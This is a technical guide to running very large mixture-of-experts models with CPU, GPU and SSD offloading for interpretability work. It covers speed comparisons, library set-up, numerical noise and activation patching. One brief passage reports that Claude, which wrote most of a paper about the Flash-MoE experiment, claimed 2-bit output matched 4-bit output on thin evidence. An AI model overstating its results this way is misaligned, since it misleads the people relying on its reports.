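When a model generates one text, each chosen expert handles only one token at a time, which is too little arithmetic to justify sending its weights to the GPU. Programs such as llama.cpp, KTransformers and Fiddler can run the experts on the CPU instead. The GPU computes attention, runs the router and sends the token's vector to the CPU. The CPU multiplies the vector by the chosen experts' weights, which are already in its memory, and returns the result. In K3, the vector takes up 14 kB and an expert about 18 MB, so sending the vector and returning the result moves about 600 times less data than sending one expert's weights.

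The programs divide the model between the GPU and CPU differently. llama.cpp normally assigns whole layers to one or the other, but it can also put the attention weights of every layer on the GPU and only the experts in CPU memory. *DALI* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that splitting by layers lets only one processor work at a time, because layers run in order. Fiddler uses sample text to find the experts used most often and keeps those on the GPU. The CPU computes the others while the GPU works.

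KTransformers has especially fast CPU code, but its best speed depends on AMX, a set of matrix instructions. AMX is largely limited to server processors such as Intel's Xeon (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Tensor Scheduling for Hybrid CPU-GPU LLM Inference on Consumer Devices*). llama.cpp supports a wider range of processors, so it is the safer choice for a laptop or an ordinary desktop.

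In *RAPIDMoE*, a paper for an April 2027 conference, Wang, Ma and colleagues compared their own system with both programs. They ran DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) on a server with two 80 GB A800 GPUs and 512 GB of CPU memory. The values are total tokens per second across the four texts.

| Program | Writing one text | Writing four texts | Reading a 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 5.4 | 5.7 | 17.7 |
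| KTransformers | 8.0 | 10.5 | 62.8 |
| RAPIDMoE | 21.8 | 43.6 | 150.2 |

Generating four answers took nearly four times as long as generating one in llama.cpp, and about three times as long in KTransformers. Tokens from different texts need different experts, and the CPU has to read each expert's weights and multiply with them. The number of texts therefore affects the running time much more when the CPU does most of the computation.

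Long prompts have the same problem. At these speeds, llama.cpp needs about a minute to read 1,000 tokens, and KTransformers needs 16 seconds. Copying the 230 GB of 4-bit weights that don't fit on the two GPUs would take about 9 seconds at 25 GB/s, and one copy could serve thousands of tokens. RAPIDMoE switches to copying layers for inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, and then reads an average of 1,905 tokens per second.

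RAPIDMoE's own speeds are for an altered computation. It runs the experts with lower router scores at about 1.75 bits per weight and the most important ones at about 4.25. Its benchmark scores are close to those of an ordinary 4-bit version, but a researcher who wants to study the published model needs a system that doesn't change precision this way. Expert Deferral, an option in KTransformers, also changes the computation by letting some expert outputs arrive late.

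### Dividing the experts between the two processors

Recent systems decide during the run whether to compute an expert missing from GPU memory on the CPU or copy it to the GPU. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (Lv, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Apex. Copying an expert takes the same time however many tokens need it, but computing it on the CPU takes longer with more tokens, so Apex copies the missing experts needed by the most tokens and computes the rest on the CPU.

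They tested this with 16 texts at a time on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, keeping 64 of the 256 experts per layer on the GPU. With no copying, a layer's experts took 3.28 milliseconds to run, because the GPU had to wait for the CPU. Copying over the four busiest experts that were not already on the GPU reduced this to 2.66 milliseconds. Copying twelve raised it to 4.22 milliseconds, because the CPU then had to wait for the GPU.

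On three models with 35 to 106 billion parameters, Apex generated text 31% faster on average than the best of three other methods, and up to 39.5% faster. Its average speedup for reading prompts was similar. Apex achieves these speedups without changing the router's choices or the 16-bit weights.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading*, extend the idea to several GPUs. Their system, AdaOffload, first measures how fast a machine copies and computes experts when it does both at once, then uses these measurements during the run to choose what fraction of the missing experts to copy. On average, it generated text 1.9 to 15.5 times as fast as the best of llama.cpp, KTransformers and Ollama (a program for running models locally).

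The largest gain was for GLM-5.2 on two B200 GPUs, and probably reflects both better scheduling and weak support for that model in the other programs. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average gain was 2.47-fold with eight requests at a time but only 1.3-fold with one, so a researcher who generates one text at a time with that model loses little by staying with an established program.

Computing on the CPU helps most on machines with a single slow PCIe connection. It helps less with more GPUs, because each can have its own connection. With one small L4 GPU and eight requests, AdaOffload generated 28.5 tokens per second, compared with 4 for a version that copied every missing expert and left the CPU idle. With eight L4s, AdaOffload reached 90.8 tokens per second and the other version reached 86.2.

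Zheng and colleagues also measured how long a prompt must be before copying whole layers becomes the better way to process it. AdaOffload switched to this method at 300 tokens on one machine and 400 on another. Many interpretability prompts are shorter than that, but a batch of them usually contains at least that many tokens in total.

### Streaming experts from an SSD

If CPU memory can't hold the model, the experts have to stay on the SSD. Engines such as WARP and Strata read an expert when the router picks it, unless it is still in their cache of recently used experts.

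This suits a laptop or desktop with a fast internal SSD and a user who wants a short text from a very large model. It helps little with prompts of more than a few hundred tokens.

Caching experts in GPU memory helps less than one might expect, because training evens out the use of the experts and no small group of them serves most tokens. Lv and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than half of the needed experts were often missing from GPU memory even when it held half of all experts, which is no better than choosing the cached half at random. Zhu and colleagues report a hit rate of only 25.3% for HybriMoE, another offloading system, on the model Mixtral-8x7B.

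WARP's cache on a MacBook holds 17 GB, less than 2% of K3's converted experts, but supplies 36% of the experts the model uses, much more than chance would predict. Each token uses about 17 GB of experts, so the cache can hold roughly those used by the previous token. Most hits occur because neighbouring tokens share experts, which is consistent with the overlap Amankulov and Mamatin measured in Qwen3-Coder.

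Running unrelated texts together weakens this effect. Zheng and colleagues ran 20 texts at a time and found that varied chat conversations used 3.6 times as many different experts as competition mathematics problems. A mixed set of evaluation questions should therefore cause more cache misses than the same number of similar ones.

Engines also try to predict which experts the next layer will need, so they can start loading them early. The usual method applies the next layer's router to the current layer's activations. This works because each layer adds only a fairly small change to the vector it receives. Lv and colleagues cite an accuracy of more than 80% for this method.

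Systems that copy only the busiest experts have a harder prediction to make. Zhu and colleagues found that HybriMoE correctly predicted the busiest expert in a batch 33–41% of the time on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 47–53% of the time on Mixtral. A wrong prediction wastes bandwidth but doesn't change the output, provided the program still computes with the experts the router picks, as Apex does.

Even perfect prediction of which experts are needed could hide only part of the loading time. In Lv and colleagues' test with a single text, copying a layer's missing experts took 3.80 milliseconds, while the GPU's expert computation took 0.73 milliseconds. If loading can start only one layer ahead, about a fifth of the copying can overlap with that computation. With 16 texts, prediction alone raised Apex's speed by 17%, dividing the experts between CPU and GPU raised it by 25%, and doing both raised it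 by 43%. Reading from an SSD takes longer still, so prediction should hide an even smaller share of the loading time unless the computation is also slow.

### Access to activations, gradients and new models

For interpretability, access to the model's internals matters more than speed. The table compares the programs unmodified, but their source code is public, so a programmer can add this access to any of them with enough work.

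| Program | Reading and changing activations | Gradients | New architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers with Accelerate | Ordinary Python hooks | Possible, but GPU memory fills up | Any model with PyTorch code for Transformers |
| vLLM | Python, with compiled graphs turned off | No | Needs support in vLLM |
| KTransformers | Python between layers, but not inside the CPU experts | Not during inference | Needs adapted code for each design |
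| llama.cpp | C/C++ callbacks | No practical support | Needs C++ code and converted weight files |
| SSD engines such as WARP | Usually only by changing the engine | No | A few models |

vLLM is partly written in Python, but it records the GPU's operations in advance and replays them, and Python hooks don't run during a replay. Turning this off makes hooks work again and costs some speed, which matters little when the weights cross a slow link anyway.

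Some circuit methods need gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. To calculate them, PyTorch goes through the layers in reverse order and uses the weights again. It therefore keeps the GPU copies that Accelerate would otherwise free, and a large model fills the GPU after a few layers. Loading the layers a second time, in reverse order, avoids this but requires custom code.

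New models usually reach Transformers early, because developers can publish their own PyTorch code with the weights. Since this code runs on the user's machine, Hugging Face advises caution and recommends loading a fixed revision. Fast engines often take longer to support new models. Zheng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for their main comparison partly because all the other programs supported it.

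The Python library NNsight makes it more convenient to read and edit a model's activations. It wraps a Transformers model and passes settings such as `device_map` on to Transformers. Accelerate then does the offloading, and layer outputs should be available as usual.

The weights themselves are harder to access. Accelerate rewrites a module's forward method to load the weights and free them before it returns, so a PyTorch hook that a researcher adds to the module's output runs only after the weights are gone. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's output matrix to the activations of an earlier layer. If that matrix is offloaded, code that multiplies by it directly gets an empty meta array. Calling the module instead works, because its hooks then load the weights. Keeping the output matrix on the GPU through the device map is simpler still.

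TransformerLens, a library for reverse-engineering language models, can load more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families. In version 3, its loading settings include `device_map` and `max_memory`, according to the API reference, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. Accelerate's hooks then move the activations between devices, and the input tokens must be on the same device as the input embedding, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.multi_gpu module*. The default number format is 32-bit, so Llama 405B would take up 1.6 TB instead of 810 GB unless the user sets `dtype` to a 16-bit format.

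The reference also includes a setting called `n_devices`, but the migration guide from TransformerLens lists it as removed, so a device map is the safer way to place layers. The guide also describes a compatibility mode that rewrites the weights, for instance by folding normalization weights into neighbouring matrices. The mode can't rewrite the empty arrays that stand in for offloaded weights, so a researcher should leave it off when offloading.

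With either library, a test on a small model is worth doing before a long run. The researcher can load the model once entirely on the GPU and once with most layers in CPU memory or on disk, save every layer's activations, change one of them, and compare the results from the two setups. This takes minutes and tests the same code that the large model will use.

A study can also use two programs, generating the answers with a fast engine and then running each finished text through Transformers with Accelerate, which records the activations for all its tokens in one pass over the weights. Both programs should use the same weights, which takes some care with llama.cpp because converting a model to its file format often changes the weights' values.

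### Common set-up failures

An error that mentions the "meta" device, such as "Cannot copy out of meta tensor", means the code used a weight that Accelerate hadn't loaded. The code may have read a weight directly instead of calling its module, as some models do internally. For such modules, Accelerate's `preload_module_classes` setting makes it load all the weights at the start. The weight file may also lack some of the model's weights, which `strict=True` reveals. Moving the whole model with `model.to("cuda")` also fails, with a RuntimeError, as Transformers' *fix(trainer): Avoid moving model with device_map* describes. Hugging Face's own training code used to do this with offloaded models.

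PyTorch normally reports an error when a calculation combines arrays on different devices, but the researcher's code can hide it. In the forum thread *Model not using all attention layers while inferencing on device_map="auto"*, a user put hooks on all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, but only layers 0 to 15 printed their names. The model was split across two GPUs, and the hook combined each layer's output with arrays on the first GPU. This failed for layers on the second GPU, and a line that ignored all errors hid the failure. The fix is to move the arrays to the same device as the layer's output and let errors appear. A researcher who looked only at the saved results could have concluded that the later layers did nothing.

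When loading a model uses up CPU memory, the operating system often kills the process without a Python error, and the log shows exit code −9. *Initialize model with empty weight causes OOM with offloading to disk* describes this failure in an attempt to load the 16-bit version of DeepSeek-R1, about 1.3 TB, with 400 GB of CPU memory and 5 TB of disk space. Nobody answered the post, but two details of the set-up are likely causes. The user had merged 163 weight files into one, and Accelerate's memory use during loading depends on the size of the largest file. The launch command also started four processes, each of which would try to load the whole model.

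GPU memory can also run out during loading. vLLM normally "pins" offloaded weights, meaning the operating system must keep them at a fixed place in CPU memory so that the GPU can copy them quickly. On the GH200, pinned memory takes up GPU memory, and vLLM's prefetching pinned weights even when the user had turned pinning off. *Respect VLLM_WEIGHT_OFFLOADING_DISABLE_PIN_MEMORY in prefetch offloader* (he-yufeng, 2026) fixed this, and the project accepted it in April. Users of older versions can avoid the problem with the zero-copy method, where turning pinning off already worked.

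Swapping, in which the operating system moves memory contents to disk to make room, gives no error message either. Generation becomes several times slower, as it did when the WARP team made the expert cache too large. A disk monitor can reveal swapping, because running a model involves reading weights but not writing many gigabytes. Continuous heavy writing means the cache or the CPU share in `max_memory` is too large.

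When an external drive is slow, the disk monitor shows a steady, low read speed and almost no writing, and the GPU is mostly idle. The read speed should be close to the speed the researcher measured for the drive beforehand. If it is near 1 GB/s or lower, the cable or enclosure is a more likely cause than the program.

If a run starts at the expected speed and slows down later, the cause may simply be other programs running, or the machine overheating and reducing its processor speed. Liu and colleagues recorded both kinds of slowdown during generation on a consumer machine. A speed estimate from the first few minutes can therefore be too optimistic for a laptop that has to run all night.

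## Checking that the offloaded model is still the same model

A researcher who runs Kimi K3 on a laptop usually wants to draw conclusions about Kimi K3. Offloading can leave the results identical to the last bit, but it can also change how the program rounds its sums, or come with changes to the weights or routing that make it a different model. Developers tend to say their programs run the full model in all of these cases, so the researcher has to check which one applies.

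Offloading can be exact in a looser or a stricter sense. Zhang and Feng count it as exact if the model's own router selects the experts, every selected expert runs, and the weights keep their stored precision. Programs that meet this standard can still round differently, so their logits may differ in the last digits. The stricter standard is bitwise equality, which requires every number to be identical. The looser standard is enough for most interpretability studies, but a few conclusions depend on the last digits.

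### When moving the weights changes nothing

With unchanged weights, an offloaded run can give different results only if the processor does different arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel threads finish usually doesn't change a language model's arithmetic, contrary to a common belief. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time. Some GPU operations do add numbers in whatever order the threads finish, but a typical forward pass contains none of them.

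A kernel is the routine a processor runs for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. If an offloaded run uses the same kernels as a normal run, on the same type of GPU and with arrays of the same shape, the logits should match bit for bit. Accelerate works this way, so a small model run both ways should produce identical logits. Any difference means that something besides the location of the weights has changed, such as the number format.

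### Why the order of a sum matters

BF16, the usual 16-bit format for language models, keeps about eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2 it can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose true sum is 1.0043.

- If the program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the result is 1.0078.
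- If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it gets 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

Real kernels usually keep their running totals in 32 bits, so a single sum rarely goes this far wrong. But they round most results to 16 bits at the end, and a tiny difference in the total sometimes moves a result to the neighbouring 16-bit value. This can happen at many thousands of points in a forward pass.

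CPU kernels split their sums differently from GPU kernels, so any program that computes experts on the CPU rounds differently from a GPU server. The difference is unavoidable for K3 because a CPU program has to use other routines for parts of the published attention code, which the developer SolshineCode found run only on GPUs.

Batch size has the same effect on a single GPU. Software libraries use one kernel for a single row of numbers and another for hundreds of rows, and the two may add in different orders. As Thinking Machines Lab explains, a prompt's logits can therefore vary slightly depending on how many other prompts run with it. Splitting a long prompt into chunks or reading earlier tokens from the KV cache can also change the order of addition. If researchers generate text with a fast engine and then record activations in one pass over the finished text, the recorded activations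 may differ slightly from those that produced it.

Programs such as Apex decide during the run where to compute each expert. An expert may run on the GPU the first time and on the CPU the next, so the same prompt could give different logits on the same machine. *IsoMoE* (2026) presents a design whose results don't depend on where the experts are, and notes that earlier work on reproducible inference didn't address this problem. WARP avoids the problem by computing every expert on the CPU, whether the weights come from the cache or the SSD.

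### From a rounding error to a different answer

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, but its output can still change between hardware settings because the top two tokens are sometimes almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. With another hardware setting, "have" was ahead, 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model predicts every later token from a different text, so the rest of the answer can be completely different.

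Thinking Machines Lab used Qwen3-235B-A22B with greedy decoding to generate 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". There were 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

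Models that reason at length are especially sensitive to small numerical differences. Yuan and colleagues ran small models in all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, more than 90% of the answers on a mathematics benchmark differed between settings in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the BF16 settings. The two models that don't reason at length had a standard deviation of less than 2 points.

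Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that 32-bit arithmetic reduces the differences between GPUs but doesn't eliminate them. They tested seven matrix multiplications on three types of Nvidia GPU, and none gave the same bits on all three. The largest differences were at most five millionths of the output's scale, far too small to change most tokens. Their own kernels, which fix the order of addition for every matrix size, gave identical bits on all three GPUs.

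In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choice of experts can also flip. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compared training runs that differed in how the software divided the work. In the first 16 training steps, almost all the flips occurred where the competing experts' scores were closest. Flips later spread to clear-cut choices because the weights had begun to differ between runs, which can't happen when a finished model is run without further training.

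A flipped expert changes the experts' combined output much more than a rounding error does. *HDA-MoE* (2026) reports tests on four models in which an expert ranked just below the router's selection replaced one of the selected experts. When the replaced expert wasn't the top-ranked one, the combined output had an average cosine similarity of 0.949 with the original. For two vectors of equal length, this corresponds to a difference of about a third of their length, around a hundred times a typical BF16 rounding error. The model adds this output to a vector that already contains the results of earlier layers, so the effect on the whole vector is smaller.

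Methods that make results reproducible normally slow inference down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the inference program SGLang that builds on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels. *IsoMoE* cites throughput drops of up to 52% when this mode is on.

An offloaded run that spends most of its time waiting for weights should lose much less speed, because the GPU has time for extra arithmetic. The same applies to 32-bit arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits and converts each matrix to 32 bits just before using it. Converting on the GPU leaves the amount of data to copy unchanged. On a card that sustains 40 TFLOP/s in 32 bits, the arithmetic for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 20 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B, while copying the weights at 25 GB/s takes 32 seconds. Loading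 the weights in 32-bit form would double the copying time.

### What WASTE's matching logits prove

The developers of WASTE, an engine now called WARP, report that its final logits for K3 agree with those of a PyTorch reference to within 0.0000036. They also report that converting K3 changes its weights considerably. The logit test is correct, but it is easy to misread as showing that the converted model is the same as the original.

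The converter splits each expert's weights into groups of eight and stores each group as three 8-bit codes. Each code refers to one of 256 stored patterns, and the three patterns add up to an approximation of the original eight weights. This takes 24 bits per group, or 3 bits per weight. According to the developer's posts and the AI-written code review on Moonshot AI's model page, the error is 19.4% for the expert weights and 11.8% for most of the always-used weights, which go from 16 bits to 4.

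These errors are far too large for the converted model to match the original to six decimal places. An error 19.4% of the size of a matrix will put its output off by about a fifth for a typical input, and K3 has experts in 92 layers. In another measurement from the code review, doing some of the multiplications with 8-bit integers, without further changing the stored weights, shifted the logits by 0.068, also far too much for such a match and more than a thousand times the reported disagreement with the reference.

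*WARP* doesn't specify which weights the PyTorch reference used, but it almost certainly used the converted ones. If so, the match shows that the engine's attention, routing and expert code compute the converted model correctly. That is a valuable check for an engine written from scratch, and Bambini reports that the team repeated it after every optimization. But it doesn't show how close the converted model is to the K3 that Moonshot published. The code review mistakenly lists the small logit difference as the "logit-level impact" of the compression.

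A separate script in the project compares the converted weights with the published originals, expert by expert. It measures the change in the weights but not the change in the model's behaviour. To measure the change in behaviour, someone has to run both sets of weights on the same prompts and compare the outputs.

Two results suggest a noticeable difference. When Bambini's team stored the always-used weights in 3 bits instead of 4, the quality of the generated text collapsed. Bambini explains that Moonshot trained only K3's experts to tolerate low precision. *Kimi K3 GGUF* reports perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text (1 is perfect). On the same text, a lossless conversion of K3 scored 1.35 and a version with about 1.7 bits per weight scored 1.88. WARP's version, at about 3 bits, would probably score between the two.

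### Programs that change the routing

Flash-MoE, the engine Dan Woods built to run Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on a MacBook, changes both the model's weights and its routing. Woods's documentation, danveloper's *flash-moe*, rates the 4-bit version's quality as excellent, but that version still uses 4 experts per token instead of 10. Claude, which wrote most of the paper on the experiment, had earlier claimed that the 2-bit output was indistinguishable from the 4-bit output. Willison found the evaluations behind that claim thinly described. Both versions used four experts, so comparing them can't show how dropping the other six affected the output.

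*WARP* measures the effect of this kind of change more carefully. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two models' probabilities for the next token:

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the probability that the reference model gives to token x, Q(x) is the probability from the model under test, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Researchers average the KL divergence over many positions in a text, and a value of zero means the two models make identical predictions. *Measuring model quantisation quality with KL divergence* (2026) explains that KL divergence shows how much a model's behaviour has changed, whereas perplexity also depends on how good the model was to begin with.

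Reducing K3's experts from 16 to 12 per token gave a divergence of 0.007 from the converted model. With 8 experts the divergence was 0.037, and the model still wrote the same greedy text on the prompts tested. With 4 it was 0.118. The developers judged the next-token probabilities still close, but the model stopped following the prompt within a few tokens. Checking only next-token probabilities can therefore miss a serious failure.

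Some offloading systems, such as SMoE, replace an expert that isn't in GPU memory with one that is, so the output only approximates the original model's. *CCAMoE* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the altered activations enter the KV cache, so they still influence later tokens after the system switches back to the normal router.

CCAMoE also runs the model using only the experts that are in GPU memory, but just to draft a few tokens ahead. The complete model, with its original routing, then checks the draft in one pass. The program keeps the tokens that pass the check, corrects the first one that fails, and deletes all the attention data from the draft. This preserves the original model's output probabilities, apart from rounding. A researcher who records activations from such a system should keep only the checking pass's activations for accepted tokens, because the drafting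 activations come from an approximate model.

KTransformers' Expert Deferral option starts the next layer before some expert outputs have arrived, so that layer's activations, and possibly its choice of experts, differ from those of the published model. Zhang and colleagues turned the option off in their comparison because it "trades accuracy for speed". Researchers who want to study the published model should turn it off too.

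### A checking procedure

The first step should be to compare the hash of each large weight file, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one listed on Hugging Face. This works only for the published files. Matching the hashes in WARP's ready-made download confirms that the converted model arrived intact, but not that it is equivalent to K3. If a program needs its own file format, the researcher should look for a lossless conversion.

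The researcher should then print the number format of the loaded weights and the number of experts per token. A program may also use less precise arithmetic than its settings suggest. Cooper and colleagues warn that Nvidia GPUs often carry out 32-bit multiplications in TF32, a format that keeps only 10 binary digits after the leading one. PyTorch's switch for TF32 doesn't affect kernels written in the Triton language, which need their own setting.

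Both machines must also receive the same tokens. Llama 3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so when Cooper and colleagues ran tests on different days, they saw what looked like large differences between GPUs. Saving the token IDs and feeding them to both machines avoids this.

The next step is to compare the offloaded model with a trusted copy of the original on a few dozen fixed prompts. The best reference is a copy running on a rented server, with the published weights held in GPU memory. An online service is cheaper but typically returns only the probabilities of the top few tokens. To test a fast engine, a researcher can also run the published weights through Transformers with Accelerate on the same machine, although this won't catch mistakes that both set-ups share.

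This comparison takes little time because it involves no text generation. Forty prompts of 250 tokens each total 10,000 tokens. A suitable program can process them all in one pass over the weights, which takes about four minutes for K3 on a fast SSD. Saving every logit in 32-bit form takes about 6.4 GB. The researcher should also save the activations of perhaps five layers spread through the model, and the router's choices in every layer.

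| What to compare | What rounding causes | What suggests an error or an altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | Changes where the top two were nearly tied | Changes where the reference had a clear favourite |
| Activations | Small differences that grow gradually | A sudden jump between two recorded layers |
| Chosen experts | Swaps between experts with nearly equal scores | Different experts where the scores were far apart |
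| A short generated text | Different wording after a near-tie | Text that ignores the prompt or breaks its format |

A sudden jump narrows the search to a few layers, and a second run that saves every layer in between can locate the fault. A tiny copy of the architecture with random weights helps with debugging because it runs in seconds. SolshineCode made a 90-million-parameter copy of K3 for this purpose. The published code left some of the copy's parameters uninitialized, which made the logits invalid, so anyone who builds such a copy has to set them first.

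Even a correct program won't agree with the reference everywhere. FriendliAI's *Which of the four builds* gives a baseline by comparing an unquantized model's logits with logits recomputed from its saved activations. The KL divergence was 0.0006, and the most likely token was the same at 99.1% of about 65,500 positions. If near-ties changed the most likely token at the same rate in generated text, a 200-token greedy answer would stay identical only about 16% of the time, so requiring identical text is too strict a test. K3 with 12 experts had a KL divergence of 0.007, well above this baseline, although the figures come from different models and texts.

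Benchmark scores are too imprecise to confirm that an offloaded model is still the same model. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* compares a re-encoded K3 with Moonshot's published results on four benchmarks. On a 100-question test of long-context reasoning, the re-encoded model scored 82.0 and the original 74.7, and even this 7.3-point gap was within two standard errors.

The researcher should repeat the comparison at the batch size and prompt lengths of the real study. To reveal the rounding noise, the researcher can run a prompt alone and then together with 15 others. Running the same set-up twice would make the noise look like zero, because a deterministic program returns the same bits each time.

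The acceptable difference depends on the size of the effect under study. Suppose a researcher changes one activation, and the gap between the logits of two answers falls by 0.8. If that gap normally varies by 0.05 between batch sizes, the effect is 16 times the numerical noise. An effect of 0.04 would be too small to trust on one prompt. It is therefore best to measure the noise in the quantity the study will report, and to use the same program, batch size and prompt length with and without the change.

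### Conclusions that rounding can change

Large effects on a given text are safe from rounding error. If removing a component lowers the logit of the correct answer by several units, a difference in the third decimal place doesn't matter. Averages over many prompts are also fairly safe, because rounding raises some results and lowers others. When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling on AIME, the standard deviation of one model's BF16 accuracy across settings fell from 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem to 0.4 points with 64.

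The exact wording of a long greedy answer may change from one machine to another, and so may the selection of an expert whose score was just above the cut-off or the ranking of components with very small effects. A claim that a model answers a question in a certain way is also unreliable if it rests on one run. If a particular generated answer is important, the researcher should save its tokens and analyse that text as a prompt. The researcher can then examine the same words on any machine, even one that would have generated different ones.

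Passing a rounding check doesn't show that results from an altered model apply to the original. WARP's 3-bit K3, for example, is compressed, which may have changed some internal features more than others. A researcher who finds an effect in it can check for the same effect in the published K3 by repeating the main measurement with the original weights on a few prompts. If the measurement only involves processing prompts, this should take just a few weight passes.

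## Circuit studies on single prompts

Researchers use circuit studies to find out which internal parts of a model produced a particular output and how information passed between them. These studies suit offloading because they usually examine one next token after a short prompt, so the model only has to process the prompt, not generate text. The same experiment can take thousands of weight passes or just one, depending on how the researcher organises the work.

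### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. The researcher needs two prompts with the same number of tokens and different answers. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which should lead to Austin, and the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, which should lead to Sacramento.

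1. Run the Dallas prompt and record the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento".
2. Run the Oakland prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but overwrite one activation, for example the output of layer 40 at the last token, with the value from the Oakland run. All later layers then compute with the new value.
4. Record the logit difference again. The change is the effect of that activation.

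If the difference falls from +3 to −2, the replaced activation carried information that determines which of the two cities scores higher. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the information is. It might be at the word "Dallas" in early layers and at the last word in later ones.

*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) distinguishes two ways to replace activations. "Noising" puts activations from the corrupted prompt into the clean run to see what breaks, and "denoising" puts clean activations into the corrupted run to see what recovers. A component can pass one test and fail the other, for instance if a backup component does the same job.

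In a mixture of experts, a researcher can also replace the contribution of a single expert. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) tests this on two models. In Qwen3, which uses 8 of 128 experts at a time, one expert in layer 44 had a specific effect on factual recall that held up on new cases, although much of that layer's effect came from outside it. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, the selected expert had no such specific effect. Researchers therefore can't assume that a fact has its own expert.

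If a researcher overwrites a layer's output at one position in Kimi K3, the original information may still reach later layers unless the researcher also overwrites the stored outputs of earlier blocks, which those layers can draw on. In an ordinary model, overwriting the layer's output is enough because it replaces everything that later layers receive from earlier layers at that position.

### 2,520 runs in seven minutes

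Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. Patching each layer's output at each position of a 20-token prompt takes 126 × 20 = 2,520 runs. If the weights move from CPU memory to the GPU at 25 GB/s, each run takes 32 seconds and the whole experiment takes about 23 hours.

But the runs don't depend on one another, so layer-by-layer batching can process all 2,520 versions of the prompt, 50,400 tokens in total, in a single weight pass. At 100 TFLOP/s the arithmetic takes about 7 minutes, and the weights load during that time. The Oakland run can share this pass too, because its activations for a layer are ready by the time the program has to insert them.

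A run patched at layer 100 is identical to the unpatched run up to that point, so it can start from the unpatched run's saved activations. This halves the work on average.

| How the 2,520 runs are organised | From CPU memory, 25 GB/s | From an SSD, 7 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 23 hours | 81 hours |
| One at a time, starting at the patched layer | 11 hours | 41 hours |
| All in one batch | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
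| One batch, each run joining at its patched layer | 3.4 minutes | 3.7 minutes |

Tokens in these models only receive information from earlier tokens, so patching position 15 can't change positions 1 to 14. Reusing the unpatched keys and values for those positions cuts the remaining arithmetic by about half, which brings the total time to around two minutes.

The batch fits on a 24 GB card if the program avoids some wasteful defaults. The vectors that pass between layers take up 1.7 GB, and two layers' weights take up 13 GB. Keeping a KV cache for all layers would add 26 GB, but the experiment generates no text, so the researcher can turn the cache off. Computing 32-bit logits at every position would take another 26 GB, but the program can compute them only at the last position, which takes 1.3 GB. The feed-forward step creates large temporary arrays, so the program should run that step on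 a few thousand tokens at a time.

If the runs still don't fit in memory, splitting them into smaller batches adds almost no time. About 4,000 tokens, or 200 runs of this prompt, are enough to keep the GPU busy while the next layer arrives from CPU memory, so thirteen batches of 200 runs take the same seven minutes as one batch of 2,520. Each batch should include the unpatched prompt, so that differences in rounding aren't mistaken for effects of patching.

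In Transformers with Accelerate, the researcher can put a hook on each layer that overwrites only that layer's 20 rows of the batch. All the runs then start at the first layer. Starting some of them at later layers requires a custom loop over the layers.

The same experiment on K3 has 93 × 20 = 1,860 runs. If routing is uniform, a 20-token prompt uses about 30% of the experts. Reading them from a 7 GB/s SSD takes about a minute, so doing the runs one at a time takes 32 hours. If all the runs are in one batch, each expert is read at most once, and reading all of them takes three and a half minutes. The batch may need less reading time, because most of the patched prompts are nearly identical and should use many of the same experts. Patching every chosen expert separately requires about 29,000 runs, or 20 minutes of arithmetic.

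Doubling the prompt length roughly quadruples the arithmetic, because it doubles both the number of positions to patch and the length of every run. For a 2,000-token prompt, patching every layer and position of Llama 405B one by one would take 47 days of arithmetic, however fast the weights load. Dividing the text into 20 passages and patching a whole passage at a time would take 11 hours, or around three with the two savings described above. At this prompt length, the GPU's speed sets the limit, so the number of weight passes is a poor guide to the running time.

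### Estimating all the effects from gradients

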